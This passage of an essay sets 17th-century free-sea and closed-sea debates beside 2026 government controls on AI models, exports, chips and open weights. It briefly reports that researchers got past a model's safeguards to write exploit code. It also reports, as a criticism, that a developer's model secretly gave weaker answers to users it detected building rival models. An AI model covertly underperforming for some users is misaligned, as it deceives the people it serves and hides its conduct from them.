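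Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic needed a licence after it received a directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The promise in the 2 June order did not protect Anthropic, because it limited only that section of the order and the Commerce Department was relying on export law. Lawfare explains that the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation.

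Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while only a small group of partners had Mythos 5. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the bypass added almost no risk, and the directive stopped foreigners from doing with Fable 5 what they could still do with Kimi K2.7, a Chinese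 model that no American official could withdraw. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models, so others could check at least part of the claim.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. This resembles Selden's rule that a prince may turn strangers away at his discretion, except that the strangers here were a private company's customers. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted that power to come from a statute, with a transparent process and technical evidence.

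On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised to give officials more early access to its most advanced models, assign staff to work alongside government testers and provide a significant amount of computing power.

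Those promises go further than the voluntary framework of 2 June, and Anthropic made them while it was under a compulsory order or just afterwards. RUSI remarks that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". Washington also put pressure on OpenAI, asking it to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

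Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* suggests that access to a hosted model may be harder to regulate than software or physical goods. That is true of sorting users, which Anthropic could not do, but shutting everyone out was easy because one company ran the service and could turn it off. The Commerce Department owned nothing in this case, but it had authority over an owner that could exclude people, and it used that owner's power for its own purpose.

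### Whether answering a question is an export

But the department's legal authority was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a company exports a technology when it sends it abroad, and makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. A person who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the weights or the code. The department had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

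Commerce could argue that access amounts to a release because it makes distillation possible. The essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Under the rules, giving a foreigner the version of a program that a computer runs is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular answers. It also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to all foreigners. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the restriction a week later.

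According to the essay, giving a foreigner access to the weights themselves is probably a release under export law. The law therefore fits the transfer of a file better than the use of a service. In practice, though, files are harder to control, because a government can have a service turned off in an evening but can't recall a file that people have already downloaded.

### What publication puts out of reach

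American export rules make an exception for software that has spread widely, and published weights qualify for it more easily than a hosted model does. The United States has never had a general control on open weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a control on weights in January 2025, but only for certain advanced closed models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. The administration removed the listing for weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

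On 16 October, China's government proposed export controls with a similar exception. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the controls would apply to deploying a restricted model abroad, but not to foreigners' use of one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft would not restrict the kind of access that Lutnick's letter cut off.

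The draft also exempts technology that a developer has already made public in an open-source release or a paper. This may be generous, but it is also realistic, since a ministry can't withdraw knowledge that is already public. The draft offers simplified licensing for new open-source exports. If officials required a licence before each new release, they could delay Moonshot's next model, though they could do nothing about Kimi K3.1 Pro. Such a delay would matter a lot to people outside China who build on its models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

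Like the emperors who punished people for teaching shipbuilding, China can control knowledge only through the people who have it and have not yet shared it. Its officials can refuse a company permission to share a model, or punish an engineer who shares it without permission, but they cannot do either to a foreigner who has already downloaded it.

Governments can still regulate the people who use a published model on their territory. On 20 November the chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarizes the findings. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and an assistant there handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid or contracted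 with a Chinese developer.

Alibaba therefore has no account it could close to stop Airbnb from using the models. Congress could pass a law against their use, because Airbnb is an American company. In Grotius's terms from 1625, Congress has jurisdiction over both the people and the territory. The chairmen cannot ban the models alone, but they recommend keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They think acting early will be cheaper. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions.

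Enforcing such a rule would first require finding the models. The House Committee on Homeland Security admits that much of their use is hard to track, and one group of its recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". Airbnb and DoorDash briefed the investigators, but a programmer running Qwen on a laptop has nobody to report to. A ban would probably change what large companies and government contractors use and have much less effect on anyone else.

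### Chips in other people's data centres

Large models also need many chips, which are easier to find than files. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but these companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule makes an exception for systems that recommend products or posts to people online.

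Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at one byte per parameter a copy of Kimi K3 would fill 35 of them. A Chinese company could rent enough chips to hold about twenty copies and stay below the threshold. Training a model of that size would probably require more chips than the threshold allows, since DeepSeek used 2,048 similar chips to train its much smaller V3 model in 2024.

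The rule continues to apply after the first sale. Suppose a Malaysian company buys chips for its own use and later starts renting them to a Chinese laboratory. If the amount is above the threshold, the company needs an American licence from then on, even though it owns the chips and they are in Malaysia. A later owner that had no part in the original purchase would need one too. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

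The fishing ban in Ulpian's case bound whoever held the estate but not the sea. A licence on published weights is weak in the same way, because it binds licensees but not the weights themselves. American officials try to attach their condition to the chip itself. This works better for a chip than it would for a file, because somebody always possesses the chip and the owner can't make another.

American officials still can't compel a data centre in Malaysia the way a shore battery could compel a passing ship. They rely mainly on other people's need for more chips, so they would have less leverage over a country that bought its chips elsewhere. Sellers and data centres must investigate their customers and who owns those customers. The Bureau also says it will consider import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion.

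The five measures reach different things and different people:

| Measure in 2026 | What it covers | Over whom | How officials could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2 June | Early government access to advanced models | Developers that agree to take part | Informal pressure, since taking part is voluntary |
| US directive, 12 June, lifted 30 June | Two closed models, including hosted access | Anthropic, and through it foreign users | An order to the company that runs the servers |
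| Chinese draft, 16 October | Listed technologies and deployment abroad, except what is already public | Exporters in China | Registration and licences before export |
| US rule, 19 November | Advanced chips | Chip sellers, and data centres worldwide | Licences, and the threat of losing future chips |
| House report, 20 November | Use of published Chinese weights, if Congress acts on it | American companies, especially contractors | Contract terms and new laws |

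### The objections of allied countries

The June directive applied to foreign users whether they were allies or rivals, so neither a British hospital nor a Chinese military laboratory could use Fable 5. RUSI argues that the directive showed allied users that they "can lose access to a frontier model overnight if the US wishes". A foreign government could not have prevented the loss of access by choosing a more reliable company, because the company providing Fable 5 wanted to keep serving its customers.

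Grotius made a similar complaint about the pope's gift to Portugal, asking how the pope could "with one word" shut out so many people who were "undeserving, uncondemned and harmless". The allies' case is weaker in one respect, because the Dutch claimed a right to sail as good as Portugal's, while users of Fable 5 had only a contract with its owner. Selden would have told the allies to get a treaty limiting the ruler's discretion.

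RUSI objects most to the way the decisions are made. Under the 2 June order, a classified test determines which models the government may ask to see first, so other countries can't know the criteria. The European Union's AI Act also lets officials demand access to models and evaluate them, but it sets out those powers publicly. RUSI wants to know who decides on levels of access, by what published criteria, and what people can do if they are refused access. These questions would remain even if the security concern about Fable 5 had been justified.

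European leaders met Trump and company heads, including Amodei, at the G7 summit in Evian that month, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the directive. Washington and Anthropic negotiated the remedy without the countries that had lost access.

Some of them are trying to depend less on American companies. The European Commission announced measures to build up Europe's own AI tools and infrastructure. In Britain, a group including BAE Systems and Thales UK said it would help design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Plans of this size take a long time to prepare, so the directive probably strengthened the case for them more than it caused them. RUSI doubts that these plans will bring full independence.

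Using open weights is quicker. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, and neither Alibaba nor the American government can take back the copies it has. But since 19 November, advanced chips bound for Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil have needed an American licence. Chips for American companies that meet the reporting rules are exempt. A Singaporean company can therefore download Qwen without permission, but it needs an American licence to import advanced chips to run it on.

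## Whose interests the two arguments served

The Dutch argued for a free sea while Portugal was keeping them out of the spice trade. Within a few years they were keeping the English out of it, and they sent Grotius to argue that the two cases were different. Selden's book also served an interest, that of an English king who wanted money from Dutch fishermen. Many of the people now arguing over open and closed AI work for companies that would gain from one or the other, so it matters how much an advocate's interest should count against the argument.

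### From free trade to exclusive contracts

The Dutch East India Company offered the people of the Spice Islands protection from Spain and Portugal. In return, the islanders promised to sell the company all their cloves, nutmeg and mace, from present and future harvests (Van Ittersum 2006, *Profit and Principle*). *Merchant Kings*, a history of such companies, quotes the directors' orders to one admiral to win the islands "either by treaty or by force".

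The contracts grew stricter over time. *Treaties, Trade and Violence* reproduces one from 1616, in which the people of the Banda Islands, who grew most of the world's nutmeg, agreed not to trade with any of the company's European or Asian competitors. Many islanders preferred the English, who paid more. In 1613 the English captain John Jourdain tried to buy cloves on the island of Ceram, and a Dutch official named Jan Pieterszoon Coen told him that anyone who bought them without Dutch consent was stealing. Jourdain wrote in his journal that he had thought the country "as free for us as for them". In 1621 Coen, by then governor-general, conquered the Banda Islands in a campaign that scholars have called genocide.

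The company's directors don't seem to have noticed that they were changing sides. Van Ittersum finds that in September 1609 they were convinced that their company alone defended free trade in the Indies. In 1611 they had Grotius draft a petition against the founding of a French East India company. He argued that the French would lose no freedom because they could buy shares in the Dutch company, although it had issued no new shares since 1602.

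### What Grotius answered in 1613 and 1615

English officials were already using the free-sea argument before they met Grotius. In *Sir Daniel Dun's Mare liberum and the 1613 Anglo-Dutch Conference*, Somos, Jones Corredera and Gallwey (2021) quote a letter in which the Earl of Salisbury accused the Dutch of violating the "Liberty of Commerce" that the law of nations allowed. They also describe a copy of *Mare Liberum* that belonged to Dun, one of the English negotiators, with 47 pages of his notes bound in. When the English and Dutch met in London in 1613, another English negotiator, Clement Edmondes, quoted the book against Grotius, its author.

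Grotius replied that free trade is the freedom to make contracts. Once the islanders had promised their harvest to the Dutch, nobody else could buy it, just as nobody can buy a house the owner has already sold. The English could still sail to the islands, and they could buy spices at the company's auctions in the Netherlands. A developer that sells answers from its model but keeps the weights makes a similar offer.

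He also appealed to fairness. The Dutch company paid for the forts and warships that kept Spain away, he said, and the English wanted to benefit from what others had done. The Portuguese had made a similar argument based on their labour, cost and danger, which he had dismissed in *The Free Sea*. He could answer that Portugal had merely found a route, while the Dutch were providing a service that the islanders had agreed to pay for.

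The English doubted that the Bandanese would have promised the Dutch company every future harvest in return for protection, especially as they were besieging the Dutch garrison at the time. The English also argued that if the islanders had broken a contract, the company should take that up with them, since the English had never signed it. Grotius blamed a few rebels. He added that Roman law had allowed people to sell themselves into slavery to save their lives, whereas the islanders had given up only their choice of customers. That reply seems to concede how little choice they had. He also held that where no effective court existed, the company could judge and enforce its own rights, which baffled the English.

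At a second conference, in The Hague in 1615, Edmondes argued that if contracts could shut the English out of the Spice Islands, they could also shut the Dutch out of Russia. English merchants had a treaty with the ruler of Muscovy and said they had traded in the White Sea long before the Dutch. Grotius answered that the English spent nothing on defending Russia, so their treaty was an ordinary trade agreement. He also denied that the English had been first at Archangel, and said that in any case no length of use could take away Dutch freedom to trade.

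The point about defence identifies a real difference, and Grotius could state it as a general rule. But that rule suited the Dutch well in 1615, because it favoured whoever kept a war fleet in the islands. A harder test would have been to ask whether Grotius would have accepted the same contract if Portugal had signed it first.

Some historians accuse Grotius of reversing himself. Van Ittersum thinks he never formally contradicted his earlier work, but shifted the emphasis from the freedom to trade to the duty to keep contracts. She also notes that he carefully denied that the company ruled the islands. As ruler, it would have owed trading rights to an ally such as England, and could then have collected only taxes, which were worth much less than a monopoly.

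The talks failed mainly for political reasons. The Dutch would share the trade only if the English joined their war against Spain, but James I forbade his negotiators to endanger his peace with Spain. In 1619 the two companies set their legal claims aside and reached an agreement.

The English also wanted some seas open and others closed. In 1609, the year *Mare Liberum* came out, James I ordered foreigners to get a licence before fishing off the British coast. *Grotius Among the English Merchants* (Suprinyak, 2022) shows that English merchants wanted the sea route to Asia open and the herring fisheries at home closed to foreigners. These positions weren't necessarily inconsistent, since Welwod had already distinguished coastal waters from the ocean. Thomas Mun, a director of the English East India Company, put less faith in legal distinctions and wrote that such titles "would be sooner decided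 by swords, than with words".

### Why the king wanted Selden's book

James had received a copy of Selden's manuscript in 1619, but nothing came of it. By 1635 his son Charles I was building a fleet and wanted legal grounds to charge the Dutch for fishing. Charles had earlier imprisoned Selden for his part in the parliamentary opposition. Selden had since been released, but he had to keep returning to court to renew his bail and wanted to be freed from it. Van Ittersum (2021), in *Debating the Free Sea in London, Paris, The Hague and Venice*, follows Selden's biographer Gerald Toomer in describing an informal bargain. The king freed Selden from the bail in January 1635 and approved the book less than four months later, and it appeared in December.

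The government soon put *Mare Clausum* to use. In April 1636 two secretaries of state told Dutch envoys in London that herring fishermen would need a royal licence. When the envoys asked how far the king's claim extended, the secretaries refused to discuss it and referred them to the book. At the same meeting the envoys defended their own right to stop ships carrying contraband to the Flemish ports, so they did not support a fully open sea either.

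That summer the king's fleet sold licences to Dutch fishing crews. Selden had relied on payments by foreigners as evidence that they accepted a ruler's title, but these crews paid because they didn't want their nets cut, so their payments don't show that they accepted the king's title.

Charles paid for the fleet with ship money, a tax he collected without Parliament's consent, and in 1637 the prosecution of John Hampden, who had refused to pay it, cited Selden's book. Yet the republic that beheaded Charles had *Mare Clausum* translated in 1652, changing the dedication but keeping the argument. The republic had just gone to war with the Dutch, after a clash over whether a Dutch admiral would lower his flag to English ships in the Channel. It needed Charles's claim to the sea, and a Latin book was of little use for persuading the English public.

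Grotius never replied to Selden. By 1635 he was Sweden's ambassador in Paris, and Sweden had its own exclusive claims in the Baltic, so another defence of the free sea would have embarrassed his employer. He also hoped for a posting to London, and the Archbishop of Canterbury had let him know he should stay out of the matter. The Dutch had also imprisoned him for treason and later banished him. He told his brother-in-law that he had material for an answer but would not hand it over because of how the people he had once served faithfully were treating him.

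The Dutch government turned instead to Grotius's relative Dirk Graswinckel, who had recently published a defence of Venice that supported its claim to own the Adriatic. Graswinckel tried to argue that the open sea was free but that a state could possess waters it controlled from land. The Venetian envoys kept asking him to change passages that might weaken their claim, while the Dutch wanted changes of their own. Then relations with England improved, and his book never came out. Graswinckel still got a pension of 500 guilders a year, which infuriated Grotius.

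### The criticism from empire

Some critics object to the free sea itself, not just to the company's failure to respect it. Wengrow (2026), in *Iran's new ocean imperium*, points out that before the Portuguese arrived, merchants sailed the Indian Ocean on the understanding that nobody owned it. In his reading, Grotius turned this freedom into a right to make war on anyone who obstructed trade. The company used its fleets to build a monopoly more complete than Portugal's. Grotius drafted letters asking Asian rulers to grant the company permanent and exclusive rights to buy their cloves and nutmeg at fixed prices.

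Grotius had supplied the rule that made the contracts binding, but it is unfair to blame him for everything that followed. When Coen attacked the Banda Islands, Grotius was a prisoner or an exile with no say in the company's policy. Van Ittersum (2017), in *Global Constitutionalism in the Early Modern Period*, argues that the rule on contracts can't be separated from the justification of Dutch empire, because the treaties in the Spice Islands were not agreements between equals.

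Another complaint is that Grotius made the sea free to exploit as well as to cross. Völkerrechtsblog's *From Mare Liberum to Make America Great Again* (2025) connects him with President Trump's April 2025 order to speed up licences for mining the seabed beyond national waters. A reader objected that Grotius had meant a common possession that nobody may take from everyone else. The author, Henrique Marcos, replied that either way the law treats the ocean as something available for use. The reader is closer to the text, since Grotius allowed common use only where it did no damage to others. But Marcos is right about the effect, because whoever has the biggest fleet gains most from a freedom to take things from the sea.

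Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, fears that Chinese open models will lead to dependence in much the same way. A country gets the weights for free, then builds its services on Chinese clouds and chips and trains its engineers to use them. It then depends on the next release, which it doesn't yet have. Her precedent is Ethiopia, which accepted $1.5 billion in Chinese credit in 2006 to build a phone network and spent years recovering its bargaining power. The Bandanese were in a much worse position because they had promised to sell to nobody else. A ministry that downloads Qwen has made no such promise, and Sharma herself notes that developers in Southeast Asia deliberately build on both Chinese and American models.

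### Do challengers favour openness?

If the Dutch are typical, companies that are behind in AI should argue for openness and companies that are ahead should argue for closure.

OpenAI fits this pattern quite well. It launched in December 2015, when Google led the field, and promised to encourage its researchers to publish. Within weeks its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Elon Musk, a co-founder, that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. By March 2023 OpenAI was ahead, and its report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025. Eleven days later Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights that August but kept its best models closed.

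Several Chinese companies fit this pattern too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection, a natural view for someone trying to catch up. Baidu, an early leader in China, argued for closed models until DeepSeek overtook it, and published its Ernie 4.5 weights in June 2025. Moonshot kept its early models closed and began publishing weights that July. A year later, with Kimi K3 close to the frontier, it added a licence condition that, according to Sharma, requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. The company seems to have grown more cautious as it gained ground, although its licences had already varied from one model to the next.

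Anthropic does not fit the pattern of companies publishing weights when they trail and withholding them when they lead. It kept Claude's weights private in 2023, when it was well behind OpenAI, and still did so in 2026, when it led. Meta also went against the pattern, becoming less open after a setback. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg called open source the path forward for AI and said that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business. A year later, after a poor reception for Llama 4, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched a new model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights, yet in July it signed the industry letter defending open weights. Meta, Google and OpenAI all gave up little by signing.

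A company's position on openness seems to follow what it sells more closely than whether it is ahead. The programmer Joel Spolsky observed in 2002 that companies try to make whatever people buy alongside their products as cheap as possible. Nvidia leads its own market but supports open models because they help it sell chips. Alibaba gives Qwen away and, as Sharma explains, hopes users will rent its cloud computing. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to their models, so they have the most to lose from publishing them. Similarly, in the seventeenth century, the Dutch company sold spices and wanted the sea open but the harvests closed, whatever its rank among the trading powers.

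This still doesn't explain Meta, which made its money from advertising throughout. Zuckerberg gave safety as a reason for caution, and he may have meant it. A handful of well-known companies isn't enough to show how often interest decides these positions, especially since almost any decision looks self-interested afterwards.

### Changing places

Liberty Fund's *Grotius & the Freedom of the Seas* explains that Grotius opened *The Free Sea* by rejecting the view that the powerful had invented right and wrong for their own benefit. Refuting his argument requires finding something wrong with a premise. Whether anyone can take possession of the ocean doesn't depend on whether a company paid a lawyer to argue that nobody can, even if Grotius's later career seems to support the view he rejected.

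His argument could also serve people who had not paid for it. Liberty Fund's *Hugo Grotius and the Free Seas* says it could just as easily have supported English claims against Portugal. In 1615 the ruler of Makassar, a trading port on Sulawesi, refused a Dutch demand to stop trading with the Spice Islands, saying that God gave all people "the sea in common". His port depended on that trade, so he had an interest too, though that doesn't weaken his reply.

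Interest is still a reason to check an argument more carefully, because advocates tend to choose the principle that suits their present position. Edmondes's question about Muscovy shows how a reader can do this by stating the rule without names, swapping the parties, and seeing whether the advocate still accepts it. An advocate who then points to a difference between the cases may be right, but should be willing to apply that difference when it counts against them.

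Andrew Ng, who used to lead a research team at Google, made a similar argument against Anthropic in his June 2026 letter *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*. Anthropic had restricted the use of Claude Fable 5 for building competing models, at first by secretly giving weaker answers to people it detected doing such research. After protests, it agreed to tell users when it did this. Ng asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding people to write competing software with its tools, and he pointed out that Anthropic had itself benefited from research that Google published freely. Ng also has an interest, because he invests in companies that build on other people's models, but Anthropic still needs to answer his objection.

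Anthropic does better on testing, since it still accepted that governments may block unsafe models after Washington had blocked two of its own. Altman's record is less consistent. Ng quotes him comparing Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then sells bomb shelters, yet OpenAI itself held back GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse. For Moonshot, the test is whether it would keep publishing its best weights after taking a long lead. The hosting clause in Kimi K3's licence suggests Moonshot already sees some limits to openness.

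A rule can pass the test and still be unjust. Spain and Portugal could each have accepted the other's half of the ocean, and the Dutch and English companies agreed in 1619 on how to share the spice trade, but the Bandanese had no part in that agreement. A fair test has to include the people who will never be able to own a fleet or a model but will have to live with what the owners do.

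## Zones at sea and tiers of access to AI

The modern law of the sea draws on both Grotius and Selden. A state rules the water near its coast, and nobody owns the ocean beyond. States took more than three centuries to reach this arrangement, partly because they could not agree on where to draw the line. In 2026 AI companies began drawing lines too. They checked some users' identity and work, then let those users do things with a model that the public could not.

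### As far as a cannon can reach

In 1610 a Dutch delegation came to London to protest against James I's order requiring foreigners to have a licence to fish off Britain. The delegation said that no prince could claim more of the sea "than he can command with a cannon", apart from gulfs within his own land (quoted in Pogies, 2021, *The Cannon. A Tool for Delimiting Maritime Space*).

The Dutch jurist Cornelius van Bynkershoek turned this into a theory in 1703. An older rule gave a ruler the water he could see from the shore. Bynkershoek asked whose eyes counted, whether the observer stood on a beach or a citadel, and whether he could use a telescope. The range of a gun was a clearer limit, because a state that can hit a ship can stop it. Bynkershoek thus kept Grotius's demand for physical control but agreed with Selden that a state could have such control over water. He added that he was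 speaking of the weapons of his own day and that, in general, a state's control ends "where the power of men's weapons ends", which implies that the line should move whenever guns improve.

States applied the idea in two ways. France and the Netherlands forbade other countries' ships to fight within range of guns actually stationed on their coasts, so a shore without a battery had no protected water. Denmark, Norway and Sweden claimed a continuous belt of water whether or not they had guns there. During the eighteenth century jurists merged the two practices into a belt three miles wide, supposedly the range of a cannon. Pogies cites the historian Wyndham Walker, who suspected that the jurists had partly invented the connection with cannon range to reconcile the states' different practices.

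The United States was the first country to proclaim the three-mile limit officially. In his letter *To Certain Foreign Ministers in the United States*, Jefferson (1793) noted that states' claims had ranged from cannon shot to the limit of human sight, which he put at more than 20 miles. He provisionally chose three miles because it was the smallest distance any state claimed, so nobody could object to it. He then applied the rule to the Fanny, a British brig captured four or five miles offshore, and found that she had been beyond American protection.

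By the 1890s guns could fire much further, and the Russian jurist Frederic de Martens argued for a ten-mile limit to match their range. Most states that used the three-mile limit kept it anyway. A fixed number was easier to apply than a principle that depended on the latest artillery.

The principle also favoured whoever had the best guns. In 1902 the Dutch colonial minister decided that local rulers in the East Indies had no right to coastal waters of their own. His chief official had reasoned that their authority reached no further than they could throw a stone or shoot an arrow.

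### The zones of 1982

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, in force since 1994, replaced the cannon with a set of zones.

| Zone | Where it lies | What the coastal state controls | What others may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea | Up to 12 nautical miles from the coast | Nearly everything | Pass through harmlessly |
| Exclusive economic zone | Up to 200 nautical miles | Fish, oil and other resources | Sail, fly over and lay cables |
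| High seas | Beyond every state's zone | Nothing | Sail, fly and fish, within agreed rules |
| Deep seabed | Beyond every state's seabed | Nothing | Mine only under a contract with an international authority |

In the territorial sea, foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, meaning they may cross as long as they don't threaten the coastal state's peace, good order or security. The convention lists what counts as a threat, including weapons practice, spying, fishing and serious deliberate pollution. The state may stop a ship that does these things, but it may not charge ships merely for passing. It may temporarily close particular areas for its security if it announces the closure and treats all foreign ships alike.

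This is close to what Grotius accepted in 1625, that a state could possess some coastal water but could not turn harmless ships away. Selden let a ruler refuse anyone he suspected, whereas a modern coastal state must point to something the ship is doing. The encyclopedia entry *Innocent Passage* notes that these rules generally count as customary law, so they also bind countries that never joined the convention.

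The 200-mile zone separates fishing from sailing, as Grotius did, but gives the fish to the coastal state, as Welwod wanted. If that state can't catch all the fish its waters can safely yield, it must give other countries access to the surplus.

The convention treats the deep seabed as "the common heritage of mankind". Its section on *Principles Governing the Area* forbids any state, company or person to appropriate any part of the seabed, and gives all rights in its minerals to mankind as a whole, with the International Seabed Authority acting on mankind's behalf. A seabed miner needs the Authority's permission first and owes it a share of the proceeds, whereas Grotius's fisherman could keep whatever he caught without asking anyone.

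### A test on the seabed

The United States never joined the convention. In *Executive Order 14285*, Trump (2025) told officials to use a 1980 American law to speed up licences and permits for mining beyond any country's waters. Congress passed the law as a stopgap during the treaty talks, as Völkerrechtsblog explains. The law disclaims American ownership of the seabed and rests on authority over American citizens and ships, which is the distinction Grotius drew between ruling people and owning the sea. Trump also asked for a report on whether countries could share the benefits of such mining, so the administration had not ruled out sharing.

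The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, spent years working through the Seabed Authority with Pacific island states as sponsors, then applied to the US government instead. On 30 September 2026 two conservation groups sued the US agency that handles the application, saying it had approved an early step without letting the public see the studies behind it, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company said in Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) that the agency expects to decide by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit.

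If the company gets its permit and starts mining, members of the convention can refuse to recognise its title to the metal, but they would still have to decide whether to act against the ships or the buyers. Grotius's argument from sufficiency doesn't help the company much, because the metal-bearing nodules it wants grow a few millimetres in a million years, and whoever takes them leaves none for the next miner.

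### Who keeps the sea open

A legal right to sail is of little use to a ship that pirates have seized. The convention lets any state's warships capture a pirate vessel on the high seas, but this helps only if a state has warships in the area.

The historian Bret Devereaux argues in ACOUP's *Collections* that free navigation exists only because strong navies maintain it. In the second century BC, Rome crippled the naval powers of the eastern Mediterranean without taking over their patrols, and piracy grew until the Roman general Pompey suppressed it by attacking the pirates' bases on land and resettling the pirates inland. States on narrow passages can also hinder navigation by charging tolls. Denmark charged ships to pass through the Øresund until 1857, and at times the tolls made up most of the state's revenue. If every country on a strait did this, trade would shrink, since ships carry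 about 80 percent of internationally traded goods. Devereaux thinks only the US Navy can now keep the sea lanes open, and he worries that Washington is losing interest in doing so.

His examples show piracy rising when naval powers weaken, though wars and collapsing states may have caused both. The Indian Ocean before 1498, which Wengrow describes as open to all, is also a difficult case for his argument, because no single navy policed it. His distinction between the right to sail and the ability to sail safely is better supported. Whoever provides that safety also decides whose ships to protect.

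No equivalent of a navy polices the use of published AI models. A government can prosecute an attacker at home, but it can't easily prosecute one who lives in a country that tolerates attacks on foreigners. Pompey's method has a partial equivalent, since the largest open models need rented machines and hosting companies can drop customers who attack others. But nobody can cut off a person running a small model on a laptop. A developer that keeps its model closed polices its use itself, and in 2026 the two leading American developers began to police some users more strictly than others.

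### Who got Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company did not plan to offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

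Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model for defence and, where they could, share what they learned. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

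On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the company's partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

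In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need tools like these, but that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release and, as far as it knew, nobody else had either. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. It did this by sending risky questions about hacking and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and it admitted that some legitimate security work would be sent there too. The public could therefore use a new model with some of its most dangerous abilities blocked, except during the weeks in June when the US government's directive shut it down.

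In October Anthropic replaced the list of partners with an application process, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes. It has three levels:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a flaw is real. Individuals can apply if they have a paid account and prove their identity, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission in order to test them. Each may have up to 75 approved users.
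- **Specialized Access** is for testing things like power grids and transfers between banks. Each organisation may have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

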